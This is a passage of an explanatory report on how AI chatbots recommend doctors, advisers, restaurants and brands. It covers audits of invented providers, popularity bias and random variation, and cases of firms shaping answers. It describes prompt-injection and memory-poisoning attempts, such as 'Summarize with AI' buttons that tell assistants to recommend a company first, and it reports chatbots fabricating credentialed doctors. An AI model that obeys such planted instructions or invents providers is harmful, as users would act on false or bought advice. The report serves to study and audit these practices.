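The changes are more reliable than the levels because matching errors affect both columns. A hospital may go unmatched only because it has a new name or is just outside the city limits. The 53-point rise for doctors is too large for matching errors to explain. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that individual doctors and nursing homes appear rarely on the web, so a model has little information about them, but they did not measure web coverage.

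A patient would struggle to spot the inventions. The fabricated doctors came with credentials and a street address, and many of the invented nursing homes were named with the city's name plus "Nursing & Rehabilitation Center". The model also answered more often with search, naming somebody in response to 93% of the questions about doctors, compared with 67% without search.

Without search, people in smaller cities got worse answers. The share of advisory firms that matched fell from 53.4% in the largest third of metropolitan areas to 36.6% in the smallest third. With search, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Doctors and hospitals showed a similar pattern, but the evidence for it was weaker once the researchers accounted for repeated questions about the same city.

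### How good the real ones are

The chatbots recommended nursing homes with above-average Medicare ratings, but the hospitals they recommended were not clearly different from average. On Medicare's one-to-five-star scale, nursing homes in these cities averaged 2.88, while recommended homes averaged 3.40 without search and 4.44 with it. Hospitals averaged 3.37 stars, and recommended hospitals averaged 3.43 without search and 3.50 with it. Medicare scores only some doctors, so Ibrahim and Zaki drew no conclusion about the quality of the recommended doctors.

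Advisory firms must disclose criminal, regulatory and civil events to the SEC. The table shows the percentage of firms with at least one disclosure, weighted by how often the model recommended them.

| | All firms | Firms with more than 100 employees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the register | 5.1% | 22.6% |
| Recommended without search | 18.3% | 31.5% |
| Recommended with search | 1.7% | 8.8% |

Without search, 18.3% of recommendations were for firms with disclosures, 3.6 times the base rate. The abstract's claim that this holds after adjusting for size is too strong, because the ratio falls to 1.4 among firms with more than 100 employees. Large firms have more employees who can get into trouble, and the model recommends large firms more often. Counting each firm only once lowers the overall rate to 9.0%, or 1.8 times the base rate, because the model repeatedly named a few large firms with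 disclosures. The excess is real on each of these measures, but counting only large firms, and each only once, leaves too few to tell. The 18.3% is still the relevant figure for a client who asks the question, since she is most likely to see the firms that the model names most often.

With search, the model recommended smaller firms more often, and the large firms it still recommended had cleaner records. The published figures imply that either change alone would have lowered the rate from 18.3% to between 5% and 6%.

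In the worked example on theory, the value of a list depended on how much more often it named excellent firms than ordinary ones. The same calculation is possible here with clean and tainted records. Without search, a firm with a disclosure received about 4.2 times as many recommendations as a firm without one. With search, a firm without a disclosure received about 3.1 times as many as a firm with one. So the same model's list was a warning sign in one configuration and mildly reassuring in the other. (It is only mildly reassuring because about 95% of firms have no disclosure anyway, and a clean record doesn't make anyone good at managing money. The SEC's category also combines events of very different severity.)

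Ibrahim and Zaki suspect that model memory favours the firms people have written most about, which would explain the result without search. When regulators take enforcement action against a firm, the news coverage makes the firm easier for a model to recall, even though the action gives clients a reason to avoid it.

Search seems to have helped most where it led to official ratings. Government websites received 35.8% of the citations for nursing homes, 10.4% for hospitals and 0.3% for doctors. Of the answers about nursing homes, 88% cited at least one government website. This association across a few kinds of provider doesn't prove that the official ratings caused the improvement.

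The benefits of search may also not last. Some of the nursing-home citations led to commercial sites that republish Medicare's ratings, so the model already gets some official data through businesses with their own interests. Ibrahim and Zaki warn that these benefits depend on providers not yet competing to be cited, and that another audit could come out differently once they do.

### Good restaurants or famous ones

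A restaurant's star rating on Google Maps is a rough guide to its quality, which no national register grades, and its number of reviews is a rough guide to its visibility. Ibrahim and Zaki compared recommended restaurants with a random sample from cities' inspection records. Restaurants in the sample had an average rating of 4.42 and a median of 357 reviews.

| | Median number of reviews, relative to the sample | Average rating, relative to the sample |
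| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight model, from memory | 5.3 times | +0.07 stars |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, from memory | 3.6 times | +0.10 stars |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, with search | 2.9 times | +0.11 stars |
| Restaurants that Google Maps itself shows first | 4.8 times | +0.17 stars |

Most restaurants have similar ratings, so a tenth of a star is a bigger difference than it seems. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore expressed both differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely restaurants vary. With search, recommended restaurants were 0.93 standard deviations above the sample in review count and 0.35 in rating. The model's recommendations leaned towards better-rated restaurants, but much more towards well-known ones.

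As the last row shows, Google Maps steered people towards much-reviewed restaurants at least as strongly as the commercial model did. A chatbot's preference for well-known options may therefore come largely from the web content it uses.

### Surgeons and scholars

Earlier audits of chatbots' surgeon recommendations mainly checked whether the recommended people existed and who they were. In April 2023, Parikh, Oca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy and Bias in Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Recommendations for Oculoplastic Surgeons*, asked ChatGPT, Bing and Google's Bard for eyelid surgeons in the 20 largest US cities. They rejected 19.8% of the 672 suggestions, including 38.3% of ChatGPT's, 15.7% of Bard's and 4.6% of Bing's. Most of the rejected surgeons practised in another city, and only 34 of the 672 names did not belong to a real person.

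The chatbots named an oculoplastic specialist 74.7% of the time when asked for an "oculoplastic surgeon", but only 46.6% of the time when asked for "a doctor who does eyelid lifts", so patients who knew less about the specialty would be less likely to get a specialist's name. Parikh and colleagues also found that gender bias varied by chatbot. Women made up 15.7% of ChatGPT's recommendations and 33.2% of Bard's, compared with 25.8% of the specialist society's members. Across all three chatbots the figure was 27.7%, close enough to the society's that the total alone would not have shown any bias.

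Haupt and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 40,500 questions about orthopaedic surgeons in four cities. According to Ibrahim and Zaki's summary, ChatGPT refused to answer just over half, fewer than half of the recommendations the researchers coded were valid surgeons, and the valid ones were disproportionately male and White. Some of that imbalance may come from the profession itself, which is heavily male.

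More recent results are far better. In March 2026, Gupta, Bhagwat and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of Board-Certified Plastic Surgeons Using Artificial Intelligence*, asked ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Claude for five board-certified plastic surgeons in every US state. All 1,000 names belonged to real providers, and 92.5% were board-certified plastic surgeons. The task was easier than those in the earlier audits, since any surgeon in the state would do and the question specified the credential. The study also didn't distinguish answers that used search from those that relied on memory. Five months later, GPT-5.6 Terra without search still invented most of the doctors it named, so search probably explains much of the improvement.

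Certification is a minimum standard that nearly all plastic surgeons meet, so patients can use it to confirm that someone is a plastic surgeon but not to judge how good that surgeon is.

There is less evidence on other professions. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) cites a finding by Barolo and colleagues (2025) that language models asked for leading physicists favour senior, highly cited ones. That may be popularity bias or good judgement, because citations measure both fame and influence. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) examines disparities by gender, race and country by asking models to name 50 real scholars in a field, repeating each request at three times of day. Audits like Ibrahim and Zaki's would be possible for lawyers, who have public disciplinary records, and politicians, who have voting records, but none seems to have appeared.

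### Famous brands

In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) studied how strongly chatbots favour well-known brands. Their 80 shopping questions, based on Italians' Google searches, covered insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. They put these to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar, with search on and off, ten times in each condition, and collected 19,200 answers. They measured a brand's popularity by the number of Google searches for its name.

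Brands in the most popular fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. The link between popularity and appearances was about the same with or without web search. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it.

One reason may be that the model's memory influences what it searches for. In travel, 45% of the most popular brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned were already in its first search query, before it had read any pages, compared with 7% of the least popular brands. Popularity mattered a little less when the question included a short description of the buyer, such as someone who wants to spend as little as possible. The effect of tenfold greater popularity fell from 0.98 answers per hundred to between 0.80 and 0.89.

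The study probably understates how hard it is for an unknown brand to get mentioned, since it includes only brands that at least one system mentioned five times. It also doesn't measure quality, and people may search for a brand because it is good.

Monaco and colleagues also ran an experiment to separate the effect of a brand's name from that of its merits. They had four models rank five real product pages and changed only the names on one of them. That page's average rank was 3.21 with its real names and 3.65 with an invented brand and product name, which is 0.44 places worse. Rewriting the page without changing any facts improved its rank by about 0.02 places. Bagga and colleagues' laboratory tests also found small gains from honest rewriting.

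When the experiment put the names of two other real brands on the same page in turn, the better-known one did not rank clearly higher, but even the less-known one ranked 0.19 places above the invented brand. Rankings may therefore depend more on whether the model recognizes a firm at all than on how famous the firm is. That would put a new adviser in Denver at a disadvantage, but not an established one with a modest reputation.

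Search greatly reduced the dominance of large advisory firms but not that of popular brands. The two audits used different models, countries and measures of prominence, so several explanations are possible. One is that a search for advisers in Denver brings up local firms, while a search for motorcycle insurance brings up the same national brands that the model already names without search. The restaurant results fit this explanation less well, because those questions were also local and search changed the results only slightly.

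### Asking the same question again

An auditor who asks a chatbot only once can't tell whether a firm's place in the answer is typical or due to chance. The best-known evidence is a study by SparkToro and Gumshoe.ai, which collected 2,961 answers from 600 volunteers and found that the same list came back less than 1% of the time. According to Communicate Online's *AI brand recommendations vary, marketers warned on tracking tools*, the three most frequent brands for a question appeared on average in 64% of ChatGPT's answers, 68% of Google's and 73% of Claude's. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports that the lists varied less in small markets, such as regional service providers, than in very large ones, such as novels.

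The study concludes that how often AI mentions a brand is worth measuring but the brand's exact rank is not. That conclusion suits Gumshoe, which sells tracking tools. However, Fishkin disclosed the connection, published the data, and told readers he had expected to find such tracking pointless, as Search Engine Journal reports. Neither he nor O'Donnell is a data scientist.

Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) have since repeated the exercise under tighter control in an academic study, *Ask Again*. Without logging in, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity each of 200 questions 50 times as if from Germany and 50 times as if from the United States. They gathered 60,000 answers in four days in July 2026. All 50 answers gave the same list in 65 of the 1,200 combinations of question, system and country, and all 50 put the same item first in 315.

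Two answers to the same question disagreed about the first item 32% of the time. About 20% of pairs contained exactly the same items, and about 15% also had them in the same order. SparkToro found far less repetition, probably mainly because its questions were different. Only a fifth of the 200 questions here were about products, and many had fairly definite answers, such as a country's main crops. Lists were less stable for subjective questions, and "Who is the best adviser?" is highly subjective. SparkToro's lists may also have varied more because its volunteers had different settings.

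A chatbot's first choice can vary between answers, so an adviser who wants to advertise that it ranks her first needs to know how many times to ask to find out who usually comes first. If one candidate leads the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points, eight answers almost always identify the leader. If the gap is 10 points or less, eight answers identify the leader about half the time, and 25 answers do so only 60% of the time. For example, if she comes first in 30% of answers and a rival does in 25%, an honest auditor with 25 answers could easily name the rival.

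The choice of chatbot matters even more. For 14 of the questions, one chatbot almost always gave the top spot to an item that another never listed. For example, when asked for folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini always listed Kambala, a buffalo race, first, while Perplexity never mentioned it.

Lists could also change because the web or the software has changed since the last question. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, checked this with German-language shopping questions on four AI search systems. They measured

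overlap = items on both lists / distinct items on either list

Two lists of five brands that share three have an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43. Answers given within 24 hours of each other had an average brand overlap of 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the market. Their cited sources overlapped by 0.32 to 0.43, about the same as for answers on consecutive days (0.34 to 0.42). Waiting a day added almost no variation, so most of it must arise each time the system answers. Schulte is affiliated with the company Aurora Intelligence.

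*Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* finds that whether a chatbot mentions a brand is mostly the same from one repeat to the next, which seems to contradict all this. But the paper presents Ranqo, a commercial tracking service that has an interest in stable measurements. Its test of stability is also easier to pass, because a famous brand that appears in every answer and an obscure one that never appears both count as perfectly stable, however much the rest of the list changes.

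Random variation also limits what an audit can show about one firm. Suppose the Denver adviser appears in 20% of answers. An auditor who asks 50 times will usually find a figure between 9% and 31%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%, the auditor needs about 290 answers before and 290 after, assuming the answers vary independently. Ibrahim and Zaki asked about advisers five times per city in each condition, which is plenty for estimating an average over 100 cities but nearly useless for estimating results in Denver alone.

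### Four faults that look alike

A bad recommendation can come from any of four faults, and an auditor needs a different test for each.

| Fault | What happens | What helps to identify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabrication | The model names someone who doesn't exist, or not in that city or profession | An official register, with a test for chance matches |
| Popularity bias | The model favours names that people write or search about more, beyond what their quality justifies | Separate measures of visibility and quality |
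| Random variation | The same question produces different names | Many repeats of the identical question |
| Deliberate manipulation | Someone publishes or changes content in order to change the answer | Evidence of who did it and why, and of what the answer would otherwise have been |

It is easy to mistake one cause of a chatbot's recommendations for another. An auditor who came across Germain's hula-hooping traffic officers and found them on no register might conclude that the model had invented them, when in fact they came from Germain's page. An adviser who drops out of a list may suspect a rival's campaign when the chatbot's answers have only varied at random. A firm with hundreds of articles about it may be famous, or may have paid for the articles.

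Turning search off gives a little evidence about where a chatbot's recommendations come from. A name that still appears can't have come from a page published last week. If a name appears only with search on, it probably came from the web, but that doesn't make it a bad recommendation, since all the good nursing home recommendations come from the web too.

Manipulation is the hardest of the four to prove because the auditor has to show that a particular page changed the answer and that someone published the page for that purpose. The other three concern only the answers and the people in them. Citations aren't enough to show which page changed an answer. In experiments by Nestaas and colleagues, Bing's answer usually didn't mention the page whose planted instruction had worked.

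An auditor who starts early enough can compare the adviser with similar advisers before and after a suspicious page appears:

effect = (change in how often answers name her) − (average change for similar advisers)

If a suspected manipulator's share of recommendations rises from 10% to 30% while that of similar professionals rises from 10% to 15%, the estimated effect of the manipulation is 15 percentage points. But auditors rarely know in advance whom to watch, and the suspect may have hired staff or won an award in the same month. Auditors can also give a model a saved set of search results with and without the suspicious page. This can show that the page affects the model's recommendations, but not who paid for it.

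Randomized experiments such as Gillani and Baig's study of invented doctors avoid the problem of coincidental changes, but they do not test real candidates. Hidden instructions are the easiest kind of manipulation for an auditor to establish, because a page about financial advice has no innocent reason to contain a command addressed to an AI system. For a paid article that contains only true statements, the decisive evidence is an invoice, which an auditor cannot get by questioning a chatbot.

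## Case reports: how firms and individuals try to shape the answers

Journalists and security researchers can interview the people who publish the pages, read court filings and trace a link back to the company that made it. They can therefore sometimes identify who uses these methods and why, which an audit can't do. Experimenters have mostly tried the methods on invented products.

*The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization* (Schneier on Security, 2024) predicted that SEO would become an industry that manipulates AI answers for clients, and that politicians as well as companies would want its services.

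### Self-ranking lists

Shopify, which sells software for running online shops, has published at least 60 ranked lists on its blog, including the best e-commerce platforms for small businesses and the best cheap ones. The runners-up vary, but Shopify always comes first. Will Oremus reported this in June 2026 in The Atlantic's *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized*. He also found at least six lists on which the design platform Figma puts its own products first, and nearly 300 from the project-management company ClickUp.

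When Oremus asked ChatGPT for the best way to set up an online storefront, it named Shopify first and cited Shopify's own rankings among its sources. Shopify declined to comment, and ClickUp did not respond. Figma replied that its lists help people understand what the company does and how it compares with other tools.

Publishing dozens of similar lists makes more sense for AI search than for human readers, who need only one. AI search may turn one question into several narrower searches, each of which could match a different list. Shopify earns money when people choose its software, even if they never visit the lists. Independent review sites need visitors, but chatbots send few. Links from ChatGPT account for less than 0.5% of traffic across the 6,500 publishers in the advertising network Raptive.

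It is less clear that the lists caused ChatGPT to recommend Shopify. Shopify is already one of the best-known companies in its field, and in Chu and Hou's experiments models always chose a well-known brand when the products were otherwise equal. ChatGPT might have named Shopify first without reading any of its lists. Oremus wrote that it wasn't immediately clear how ChatGPT had arrived at the recommendation.

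### Praise on other people's websites

Unlike Shopify, whose lists show who published them, the marketing company First Page Sage plants praise for its clients on websites that appear unrelated to them. Its chief executive, Evan Bailyn, described the method in a January 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, summarized by PPC Land (2026). The company puts what it calls a "brand authority statement" on at least ten websites, most of which belong to its other clients. If several company blogs describe a hot tub as the highest rated for sciatica, that can be enough for ChatGPT to name it first when asked about hot tubs for the condition.

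Ten blogs that repeat one agency's sentence look like ten independent opinions, as do the copied endorsements in the feedback loop described earlier. The question is also close to a data void, a topic on which little reliable information is available. Nick Koudas, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the Journal that an AI is easier to sway on subjects where it has less information.

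Bailyn also described failing to help a client that wanted ChatGPT's answers to present the company as based outside China. Major media had already reported the company's origin, and "We can't fight against that," he said. This account is more believable than most vendors' claims about their work, since an agency has little to gain from inventing a failure. It also suggests that some clients want to hide true facts as well as publicize them.

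His evidence of success is weaker. He said 44% of his clients' referrals now come from AI platforms, whereas a year earlier 90% had come from Google. But chatbot referrals across the web tripled in the year to September 2025, so his clients' share would probably have risen without his help. OpenAI told the Journal that it takes steps to detect and disrupt low-credibility sources and suspected covert influence.

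Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that moderators of Reddit's biohacking forum accuse companies that sell peptides and hormone replacement therapy of secretly spamming the forum so that AI chatbots will pick up the posts. According to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*, many of the suspect accounts have long posting histories, and some may belong to real people who are paid to take part. Such accounts would avoid the barriers Liu and colleagues met when they tried to post on Reddit from new accounts.

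The moderators identify these posts largely by what one of them called "pattern recognition", and they worry about punishing genuine users by mistake. They know their forum well, so their suspicions deserve some weight. But an enthusiastic customer and a paid one can write the same post. The moderators also have to guess whether the author was trying to reach chatbots or only the forum's readers.

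### Instructions behind a button

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were adding a second request, telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. This attempt at stored-memory poisoning has an advantage over an instruction hidden in a web page. The text arrives where the user's words normally go, so the assistant may treat the company's wish as the user's preference.

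Microsoft's researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 different instructions of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive instructions were written to save a complete sales pitch, with product features, in the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the practice to free code and website plugins, marketed as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". A company can therefore use such instructions by installing a plugin, perhaps without anyone there reading them.

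These were attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the links, how often an assistant saved the note, or whether any later recommendation changed. It found that the instructions' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its most alarming example is a fictional finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider on a poisoned assistant's advice.

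An instruction changes a recommendation only if several steps all succeed. Suppose 5% of the people who receive a link click it, the assistant saves the note half the time, a fifth of those users later ask a relevant question, and the note changes half of the answers. The link then affects

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0025

or one recipient in 400. These numbers are only assumptions, but they show how a tactic can fail with nearly everyone and still be worth using. A newsletter with 100,000 readers would change answers for 250 of them at almost no cost.

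Far more than 31 companies could be using this practice, since a review of email misses buttons that people click while browsing. Microsoft also sells products that detect such links, so it has a commercial reason to publicize the threat, though not to invent the instructions it found.

### A change across a whole marketplace

Sellers may also adapt to AI gradually, without hiring an agency. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) looked for signs of this in more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They asked whether the 5 million listings created after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 gave an AI agent more to base a decision on than the 1.06 million created before it.

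They first had GPT-5-mini, as a stand-in for ChatGPT, decide whether to select or pass over each product, and balanced the sample so that both decisions were equally common. They then trained a smaller model to predict those decisions from the text of the listings, and another version to predict them without any text. The information in a listing, measured in bits, is the difference between the two:

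information = log₂ P(decision, given the listing) − log₂ P(decision, without it)

Without the text, the model gives the actual decision a probability of 0.5, which is chance. If the text raises this to 0.8, the listing contains 0.68 bits. A listing that made the decision certain would contain 1 bit.

Older listings averaged 0.645 bits, 0.355 below the maximum of 1. Newer listings averaged 0.143 bits more, which closed 40% of that gap. The probability that the smaller model typically assigned to GPT-5-mini's actual decision therefore rose from about 78% to 86%.

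| Comparison | Change in information (bits) |
| --- | --- |
| Newer Etsy listings against older ones | +0.143 |
| The same, allowing for price, reviews, ratings and discounts | +0.117 |
| Older listings after GPT-5-mini rephrased them | +0.019 |
| Standardized drug descriptions, before and after ChatGPT's release | About 0 |
| Information that human readers can use, newer listings against older ones | −0.015 (no clear change) |

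The drug descriptions make it unlikely that the whole effect comes from a general trend over time. The rephrasing test suggests that AI-polished wording isn't the main cause either, and a commercial detector classed fewer than 4% of the newer listings as mostly written by AI. However, GPT-5-mini had to keep the facts the same when it rephrased the old listings. A seller who has a chatbot write a listing from scratch may include more details than she would have thought of herself, and the test doesn't cover that.

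The timing only partly fits the idea that sellers adapted their listings to AI. The information in listings jumped in the first half-year after ChatGPT's release, then declined, and rose again once ChatGPT could search live pages in late 2024. The second rise fits with sellers writing for AI search, but the first is harder to explain because ChatGPT couldn't yet read new listings. Frey and Ethayarajh suggest that sellers may have started writing for ChatGPT too early and cut back when they saw no benefit. Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite* mentions that many people on sellers' forums were debating how to optimize for automation.

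All the listings come from a November 2025 snapshot, so the older ones had stayed up for at least three years and may not be typical of their time. This probably doesn't explain the jump. If long survival made listings less informative to a model, the effect should grow steadily with age, but the researchers found no such trend among listings from before ChatGPT.

Text can be more informative in this sense without being more persuasive. The word "junk", for example, made GPT-5-mini's decisions easier to predict, presumably because it made rejection more certain. Buyers might even be better off in a marketplace where an agent can more easily tell which products to reject. Frey and Ethayarajh don't claim that ChatGPT caused the change or that sellers intended it, and they point out that some sellers may have copied successful competitors.

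They also used the number of reviews as a rough measure of sales. Among newer listings that the agent would select, each additional bit was associated with 81.9% more reviews. This fell to 15.5% when they compared listings by the same seller and adjusted for age. At that rate, the average increase of 0.143 bits would be associated with about 2% more reviews.

The change did not appear in art, collectibles, books or music, and it was larger than average in electronics. Chicago Booth attributes the absence to restraint by sellers whose customers dislike AI. That is plausible, but a description of a painting may also have less room for facts that a model can use.

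### Repairing a person's image

Firms usually want a place on a list, but an individual may be more worried about what a chatbot answers when someone types in their name. The investor relations adviser Evan Pondel describes an executive whom one business publication had covered unfavourably for nearly 18 months. When asked for a profile of him, ChatGPT wrote a "vitriolic biography" based on those articles. Pondel doesn't name the executive, so readers can't judge whether the articles were fair.

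Reputation firms offer to fix AI-generated answers about their clients, and most accounts of this work come from the firms themselves. In Search Engine Land, the head of one firm describes repairing the image of a marketing company that had faced plagiarism claims nearly a decade earlier. The claims had since been dismissed, but people could still come across them in Wikipedia and AI summaries. If that is accurate, the company had a fair grievance. The article does not name the client, "for the sake of privacy", so readers cannot check the result.

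Other accounts may themselves be examples of the service they describe. *How to fix what ChatGPT and Gemini say about you* (Jones, 2026) argues that AI tools repeat what they find online, so fixing the sources fixes the answer. The article appeared in the "Contributed" section of The Next Web, a technology news site. It says the firm Reputation Resolutions "leads the industry" and calls its co-founder the industry's leading expert, without explaining who ranked them. AI search could retrieve this page, with a news site's name attached, when someone asks for the best reputation firm. The advice is also too optimistic, because some chatbots in Liu and colleagues' experiment kept citing articles after the researchers had deleted them, and Jones accepts that a model may repeat an old lawsuit it learned about in training.

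The best-documented case of covert work for individuals involves Wikipedia. Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) discusses the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's finding that a London communications firm had paid an editor to launder the pages of high-profile clients. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at Citizen Lab, said that small edits "punch above their weight" because people hardly notice them, and that the altered account is hard to retract once it spreads. Wikipedia was the site ChatGPT cited most often in Liu and colleagues' survey, so an edit that survives there could plausibly affect ChatGPT's answers. Citizen Lab's note doesn't report whether any of these edits did.

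Political candidates have also begun to pay attention. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* cites an estimate that people ask chatbots 650,000 questions about politics each week. The estimate comes from a study by Evertune, an AI marketing company, commissioned by a public relations firm. NOTUS also reports that two analytics chiefs from Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign have built a tool that records three chatbots' answers about candidates and the sources they use. The local news site Stocktonia reports that the group Run for Something launched a similar tool, partly because campaigns have little idea how chatbots reach their conclusions.

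These tools only monitor answers. Campaigns & Elections' *Five Ways Campaigns Can Win AI Search* recommends changing them by publishing more facts on the candidate's own website. Candidates control about 15% to 20% of the pages that chatbots cite on common voter questions, and according to the article, adding content raised this share to 30% or more in its own tests. Candidates face the optimizers' dilemma too. A spokesperson for the Republicans' Senate campaign committee told NOTUS that any campaign that ignores chatbots "is at risk of falling behind".

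### Damaging a rival

A firm can also gain if a chatbot's answers put people off its competitor. The most detailed allegation of this concerns Codesmith, a company that runs intensive programming courses. In *The Story of Codesmith*, the consultant Lars Lofgren describes asking ChatGPT whether Codesmith was any good. The answer raised the same doubts about its graduates' results that he had seen on Reddit. Every Reddit thread he had found while researching the company came from one forum about coding courses, whose moderator had co-founded a competing firm.

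ReddVisible's *When Competitors Become Mods*, which cites legal filings reviewed by The Verge, says the moderator systematically posted negative material about Codesmith, deleted positive mentions and banned people who defended it. A forum thread calling Codesmith an "enormous waste of money" was the second ordinary Google result for the company's name. The newsletter also says that Codesmith lost 80% of its revenue and that founders of other coding schools publicly defended it.

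If the allegations are true, the moderator could remove the other side's posts as well as publish his own, whereas people who only plant posts in a forum can't remove anyone else's. AI search can't retrieve a deleted post, so a model that reads the forum would find apparent agreement among its users and no sign that opposing posts had been removed.

It is unclear from this case how much ChatGPT contributed. Prospective students could read the same threads through Google, and demand for programming courses may have fallen for other reasons. Some of the criticism may also have been sincere. Lofgren says he is convinced that one person caused the damage, rather than the quality of the courses. ReddVisible, a marketing newsletter, is a second-hand source for the filings.

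### The practitioners' defence

Aleyda Solis, who founded the marketing agency Orainti and was quoted in the Journal's investigation, wrote that it had failed to distinguish practitioners who help brands appear in answers "for which they deserve to be shown" from those who promote brands that don't deserve it.

In several of these cases, trying to shape a chatbot's answers can also give people useful information. Digiday reports that the supplement maker Olly has been adding questions and answers to its product pages and writing more educational blog posts. A candidate who publishes her positions on her own website gives voters information they may well want. And if a chatbot keeps repeating a dismissed accusation, or confuses someone with a namesake who was arrested, publishing a correction makes its answers more accurate.

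Defenders of optimization also argue that it helps small firms. Bailyn's clients are mostly obscure companies that make things like industrial fittings, and ordinary search may never have shown them to many buyers. Shopify vice-president Archie Abrams told Indig (2026), in *Special episode*, that AI shopping already rewards brands shoppers haven't heard of. Shopify's orders from AI were 3.3 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, though they started from a small base. But Shopify earns money from small merchants, so it has a reason to be encouraging. These brands may also have benefited without optimization. In Ibrahim and Zaki's audit, smaller advisory firms appeared more often as soon as the model searched the web.

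The argument about small firms doesn't apply to Shopify itself or to ClickUp, which are both large, established companies. Few small competitors could write 300 lists in reply. Figma's defence, that its lists explain what it does, would justify a page about Figma but not a ranking. By ranking products, Figma also tells readers that those below its own are worse, and it has an obvious interest in readers believing that.

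"Deserving" is a difficult standard to apply, because whoever applies it is usually being paid. The hot tub company may sincerely believe its product is best for sciatica. Neither the chatbot nor its user can check whether an agency's clients deserve their rankings.

An easier test is whether the content would still work if everyone could see who was behind it. Olly's product pages would, since customers already know that Olly wrote them. The planted statements about hot tubs depend on looking independent, as did the paid edits to Wikipedia. Hardly anyone would let an assistant permanently favour a company in exchange for a summary. Shopify's lists are borderline, because Shopify's name is on them but someone who reads only ChatGPT's answer may never notice it.

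Dan Houy, who founded Lorelight, a tool that tracked brands in AI answers, came to doubt that brands needed special methods to appear in them. He closed the company's tool in October 2025. According to PPC Land, he had concluded that the most visible brands all had good content, press coverage and a strong reputation, and that there was "no secret formula". Arguing against his own product makes him more credible than most vendors, though founders of struggling companies also have reasons to blame the market. His observation applies best to brands that already have a reputation. It provides little evidence about whether a planted statement can make an unknown hot tub maker more prominent in answers to a question that hardly anyone has written about.

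### Which cases come to light

The known cases are probably not typical. Oremus could count Shopify's lists because Shopify publishes them under its own name. Bailyn, whose agency benefits from publicity, explained his method to a national newspaper. The allegations about Codesmith's rival reached reporters through legal filings. A business that quietly pays three bloggers leaves no similar public record, so these reports can't be used to estimate what share of ordinary firms optimize. Microsoft identified 31 companies, but not out of a known total, and the Etsy study measures an average change in listings without identifying which sellers were optimizing.

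Tactics may also lose their effect before anyone has measured it properly. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* analyses more than 2 million citations and reports that citations of self-serving lists fell 30% in a single month. Seer is a marketing agency that advises companies on AI search, so this figure also comes from a vendor, and a list that loses citations may still have influenced answers while it had them.

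Success stories are especially poor evidence because AI answers vary so much by chance. If 1,000 firms buy a service that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of appearing more often next month through random variation, about 50 will see an improvement. The vendor can publish those 50 as case studies without stating anything false.

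## Surveys, experiments and cases on chatbot endorsements as social proof

A firm can ask a chatbot many times and publish only the answer that puts it first. That answer then reaches people who never asked the chatbot. It appeals to social proof, the tendency to take other people's apparent approval as evidence that something is good, but here the approval comes from software that may have drawn on the firm's own pages.

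### How an answer becomes an advertisement

On 26 March 2025 Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador, asked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, who the most popular president in the world was, and told it to answer in one word. Grok answered "Sheinbaum". According to the Spanish news agency EFE, Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, showed the exchange at her press conference the next morning and said the answer was self-explanatory.

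Grok's one-word answer, naming Sheinbaum, left out nearly everything a voter would need to judge it. Noticias NPI reports that when users challenged the answer, Grok cited approval ratings of 66% for Sheinbaum and 52% for Donald Trump, drawing partly on Morning Consult polls. EFE puts her approval that month at 85%, which according to The Brazilian Report was about level with Bukele's, so the one-word limit made a near tie look like a clear win. Still, this endorsement was less open to cherry-picking than most. Bukele asked in public and presumably hoped for another name, so Sheinbaum could choose whether to share the answer but could not have picked the best of many attempts.

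In November 2025, Grok's praise of Elon Musk, whose company built the chatbot, spread because users found it ridiculous. According to The Daily Dot's *Second-hand embarrassment*, one user asked Grok whether to pick Musk or one of two professional quarterbacks in an American football draft, and it answered "Elon Musk, without hesitation". The question allowed only three answers, one of them Musk, which made a quotable reply likely. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", but MobileSyrup (2025) points out that a question about the single greatest person in history had not mentioned him.

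Firms use such answers more deliberately. In *This Simple Strategy Got ChatGPT to Recommend My Business to People*, published in Entrepreneur in October 2025, the marketer Neil Patel writes that ChatGPT named his company although he had neither bought an advertisement nor pitched to OpenAI (Patel, 2025). He says buyers see AI as unbiased, so a mention "feels like a neutral third-party validation". He also offers four ways to increase the chance of a mention, which, if they work, make the validation less neutral than it feels.

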